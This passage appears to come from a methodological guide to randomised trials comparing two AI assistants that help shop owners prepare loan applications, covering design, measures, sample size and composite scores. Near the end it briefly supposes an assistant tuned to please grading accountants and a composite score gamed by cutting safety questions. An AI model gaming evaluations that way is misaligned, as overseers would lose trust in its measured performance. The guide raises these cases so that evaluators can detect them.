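The evaluator first sorts the owners by whether they keep their own books and whether their sales are seasonal, then randomly divides each of the four resulting types equally among the three groups. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) describes a similar trial, in which students wrote business plans. The trial assigned students individually within classrooms, partly to separate the effect of the AI from differences between teachers. About 65% went into the AI group, which the schools probably liked but which reduced precision, because 350 people split that way provide about as much information as 319 split evenly. One of the five randomised sites produced no usable business plans, which is another reason to save each application as soon as the owner finishes it.

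Assigning individuals is risky if they talk to each other. An owner with B might mention the Christmas question to a neighbour with A, who then corrects the forecast, and the trial would understate B's advantage. Researchers call this spillover. The guidelines suggest assigning whole groups of people who are likely to influence each other, such as all the owners in a town, but that takes more participants. With m owners per town, and a share ρ of the variation in marks due to differences between towns, the number needed grows by a factor of

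1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten owners per town and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, so the study would need 45% more owners. Recruiting only one or two owners from each town would be cheaper, and few of them would know each other.

Owners in the usual-tools group might also sign up for B if it is on public sale. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an "amnesty" at the end that lets people admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Promising the usual-tools group free access to B after the last measurement would give them less reason to break the rules.

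The assistants can change during the trial. One interviewee, planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests although its name had stayed the same, and the earlier version was no longer available. The evaluator should ask the provider to keep one version running for the whole trial, record the version with every conversation, and send the same dozen test requests each morning to catch unannounced changes. Owners should also use A and B during the same weeks. If an update then reaches both assistants at once, the comparison stays fair, though the result describes a mixture of versions. If only one assistant changes, the evaluator should report the periods before and after the change separately.

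Owners will know they are using an assistant, but the evaluator can avoid telling them which one is supposed to be better, because owners who think they have the improved version might try harder. That problem remains in any comparison with the usual-tools group, because its members know they were given nothing new.

### What to measure, and when

| When | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|
| Before assignment | The owner's goals, experience with AI and score on a short test of spotting errors in a forecast; a copy of the sales ledger |
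| While the owner works | Hours spent by the owner and any helpers; the conversation, if the owner agrees |
| When the owner calls the application finished | A copy for grading; which important facts reached it |
| Six weeks later | A second error-spotting test, without AI |
| Two weeks after the bank replies | The owner's judgement of the help; progress on the goals |
| The following August | Missed repayments; goals that take longer to check |

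Two accountants mark each saved application out of 100 without knowing which group it came from. They see the ledger, so they can check the forecast against the shop's actual trading. The guidelines call for one main outcome, chosen in advance, so researchers can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. The accountants' mark is the best choice here because it is available for nearly everyone within weeks and, unlike an output score, reflects any changes the owner made to the draft. The mark is still an expert's opinion, not a direct measure of the benefit, so the later measures matter too.

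To measure the owner's contribution, another accountant reads the ledger beforehand and lists facts that should affect the forecast, such as the Christmas trade or a large insurance bill in June. The accountant doesn't discuss the list with the owner, because a question about Christmas would remind them to mention it. The evaluator then checks whether each fact reached the application, and whether the owner volunteered it or the assistant asked for it. If owners using A include half of the listed facts and owners using B include nearly all, the evaluator can see how much B's questions added.

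In the error-spotting tests, owners look for planted mistakes in a forecast during a video call with a shared screen, which makes it harder to consult an assistant. Half of the owners take one version first and half the other, in case one is easier. The usual-tools group shows how scores would have changed anyway. A few evenings with an assistant probably won't weaken anyone's bookkeeping skills, so the tests mainly measure what owners learned, for example whether B's questions taught them to look for seasonal sales in the next forecast. Detecting lost skill would require following owners through many forecasts over a year or more.

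A natural time to ask owners for a delayed judgement is when the bank replies. An approved loan could make a bad draft look good, but in this study the accountant would already have warned the owner about the lean months. Random assignment also makes the goals easier to interpret, because it spreads owners who set themselves easy goals across the groups.

Kulveit and colleagues' own list of measures helps to check for gaps. They divide them into three dimensions:

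- how well the person and AI do the task together, including the quality and novelty of the result, the time and resources it takes, and how steady performance is across conditions
- what the work does for the person, including their experience, learning, mental effort, sense of control, and whether they rely on the AI when they should
- how smoothly the two work together, including the effort spent on communication, shared understanding, responsiveness, and recovery from mistakes

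The loan study covers the first dimension well and the second partly. A question about mental effort would be easy to add, and the conversations would show how often an owner had to correct a misunderstanding. Smoothness shouldn't count as a benefit by itself, though, because B's questions interrupt people on purpose. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend choosing measures to suit the work, and a loan application involves two kinds. When an AI drafts and a person edits, they would give priority to how much the result improves and how easy it is to revise. When an AI advises and a person decides, they would look at how well the person judges when to overrule the AI.

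*From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) offers a broader set of measures, the Language Model Utility Taxonomy, or LUX. It sorts measures into performance, interaction, operations and governance, and has a web tool that lists measures for each part. An evaluator using it would notice that the loan study leaves out what each application costs to produce and how the provider stores the shop's sales figures. But LUX describes the model and the setting where people use it, and none of its nine dimensions covers what a user can do afterwards or whether the user's plans worked out. Levinson and Feldman call it a framework rather than a metric, and it works best as a checklist.

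Following owners for months raises a serious privacy problem, since their ledgers and bank letters could embarrass them or help a competitor. The guidelines recommend asking for separate consent to each use of the data. An owner who allowed grading of the application but refused to share the conversation could still take part in the main comparison. Independent researchers, rather than the assistant's provider, should hold the file that links names to results. They could publish the marks and hours but not the documents, because people in a small town could identify its only gift shop from them. These precautions make the work harder for other researchers to check, though an outside auditor with access to the full records could partly make up for that.

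### How many owners?

The sample size needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the accountants' marks have a standard deviation of 20 points and the smallest difference that would matter to the company is 6 points, or 0.3 standard deviations.

The estimated difference will vary by chance from one trial to another, and its standard error measures by how much. At the 5% level, researchers count a difference as detected if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. As Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero for the estimate to pass that mark 80% of the time. With n people in each group, the standard error is √(2/n) standard deviations. For a true difference of d standard deviations, therefore,

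d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × (2.8/d)²

When d is 0.3, n is 174.2, so the study needs 175 owners per group, or 525 in all. If a fifth of recruits drop out, the evaluator has to start with about 660.

The guidelines would set a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI, which raises the required sample size to about 296 per group. The stricter threshold makes sense for a public claim that assistants help small businesses. A company that has to release either A or B can reasonably use 5%, since wrongly picking A is about as bad as wrongly picking B.

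At £150 per owner and £120 for marking each application, the smaller study would cost about £162,000, plus the researchers' time. Most evaluators will find that expensive, but they can reduce the cost. Adjusting for the first error-spotting test removes some of the noise, because that test helps predict an owner's mark. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.6, the evaluator would need only 64% as many people, or 112 per group. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often release products in stages. If the company randomly chooses who gets B first, the customers still waiting can serve as the comparison group at little extra cost.

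Studies of this kind have often been much smaller. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A study that splits 110 people into two equal groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.53 standard deviations or more.

Finding out whether B helps some owners more than others can take far more people. If half of the owners keep their own books, the evaluator has to estimate B's advantage over A in each half, using half as many people, and subtract one estimate from the other. The standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall advantage. The table gives B's advantage in standard deviations.

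| Owners who keep the books | Other owners | Average | Difference between the two | Owners needed per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2,788 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 697 |
| −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 175 |

In the top row, which is Gelman's case, the difference between the two kinds of owner is half as large as the average advantage, and detecting it takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average advantage. The middle row corresponds to the guidelines' advice to plan for about four times as many. A study with 175 owners per assistant would have only a 10% chance of detecting the difference in the top row. If it did, its estimate would on average be more than three times too large, because only an exaggerated estimate could pass the threshold.

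The bottom row shows that some differences are much easier to find. If B helps one kind of owner and harms the other by the same amount, a study of the original size can detect the difference, even though the two effects cancel out in the average. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* calculates sample sizes for 12 such patterns, which vary by whether the effect shrinks, disappears or reverses between groups.

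A reversal is quite plausible for shop owners. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports an experiment that gave some Kenyan business owners an assistant based on GPT-4. The assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But it lowered performance by nearly 10% among owners whose businesses had been doing badly, and may have raised it by over 15% among those who had been doing well. Both groups seemed to ask similar questions and get similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The loan study should therefore specify in advance that it will compare owners who keep the books with those who don't, and treat any other subgroup as a lead for a later study.

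Detecting rare harms also requires many people. If the accountant had to warn 20% of owners with A and 10% with B, the evaluator would need about 200 owners per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 10% and 5%, the evaluator would need about 430 per group. The report should therefore give the number of warnings in each group even if the difference could be due to chance.

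*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial run of a laboratory study with volunteers. It concludes that such studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do, rather than for statistical power, because regulators and designers don't currently need one unambiguous answer. That is good advice for a pilot, since watching 20 owners work would reveal confusing questions and missing measures before the evaluator spent £162,000. But a company choosing between A and B does need an answer, and a study of 20 owners can't provide one unless the difference is very large.

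### One score or several?

Once the results are in, the evaluator could report each measure separately, as a profile, or combine them into a composite. Torisan (2025), in *A Formalization of the Extended Collaborative Intelligence Index (X-CII)*, proposes a composite of quality (Q), efficiency (E) and safety (S), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

index = [(Q^0.25 + E^0.25 + S^0.25) / 3]^4

The powers lower the index when results are uneven. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63 but give an index of 0.49. That suits the loan case, where great speed shouldn't make up for a loan the shop can't repay. To compare a person and AI working together with either one alone, Torisan divides their joint index by the higher of their separate indexes, much like expressing synergy as a percentage.

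Torisan tested the index only on simulated data. Against the easier of two baselines, collaboration typically scored 107% in simulations where it had a modest advantage and 98% where it had a disadvantage. These results illustrate how the formula behaves but are not evidence about whether people gain from working with AI.

The formula also weights the three parts equally, and that choice can determine which assistant ranks first. The table uses invented results, and its last column reweights Torisan's formula so that safety counts for half and the other two parts for a quarter each.

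| | Quality | Efficiency | Safety | Index, equal weights | Index, half the weight on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Assistant B | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

A wins with equal weights, but B wins once safety's weight passes about 35%, and nobody could convincingly defend 33% over 36%. The safety score itself also depends on a judgement about how much worse it is to miss a problem than to raise a false alarm. A profile lets owners decide based on their own circumstances. An owner with savings and no free evenings might reasonably choose A, while one who is close to insolvency should choose B.

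A composite is also easier for a developer to exploit. Suppose B's developer removes most of its questions, which raises efficiency to 0.80 but lowers safety to 0.60. With equal weights, the index rises from 0.68 to 0.71, although more owners are now ready to apply for loans they can't afford. A profile would show the drop in safety. If a company needs a single number to make a decision, it should fix the weights before seeing any results, as the guidelines require, and publish the separate measures as well.

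The design gives some protection against tuning because the owners bring their own applications, which leaves a developer no fixed set of answers to train on. A developer could still learn what accountants like to read, so later trials should use different accountants and sometimes a different task, such as deciding whether to sign a lease. If marks rise from one trial to the next but the number of warnings doesn't fall, the assistant has probably got better at pleasing accountants.

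The guidelines include a template for stating a result in one sentence, which for the loan study might read: "Among owners of independent British shops applying for loans of £10,000 to £50,000, giving them assistant B instead of A raised accountants' marks by an estimated 6 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 2 to 10) over two months; claims about other borrowers, tasks or versions need further evidence." A company's claim that its assistant "helps small businesses grow" probably goes beyond the study if it can't be stated in this form.

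Naming the versions matters because the provider may replace both assistants within months. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that researchers can't simply rerun a trial on a new model as they can a benchmark, because they have to recruit new people. The evaluator can instead run a series of smaller trials in which owners use either the newest assistant or the previous one. If B beats A by 6 points and C later beats B by 4, C is probably about 10 points better than A, though the errors of the two trials add up and owners may have become more skilled with AI in between. Including a few owners who still use A would help check this estimate, if the provider keeps A available.

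Some of a trial's findings should remain useful after the assistants it tested are replaced. The 6-point difference applies only to the two versions compared. But if it came mainly from owners who don't keep their own books, and mainly from one question about seasonal sales, a developer could have the next version ask that question and test it on simulated owners the same week.
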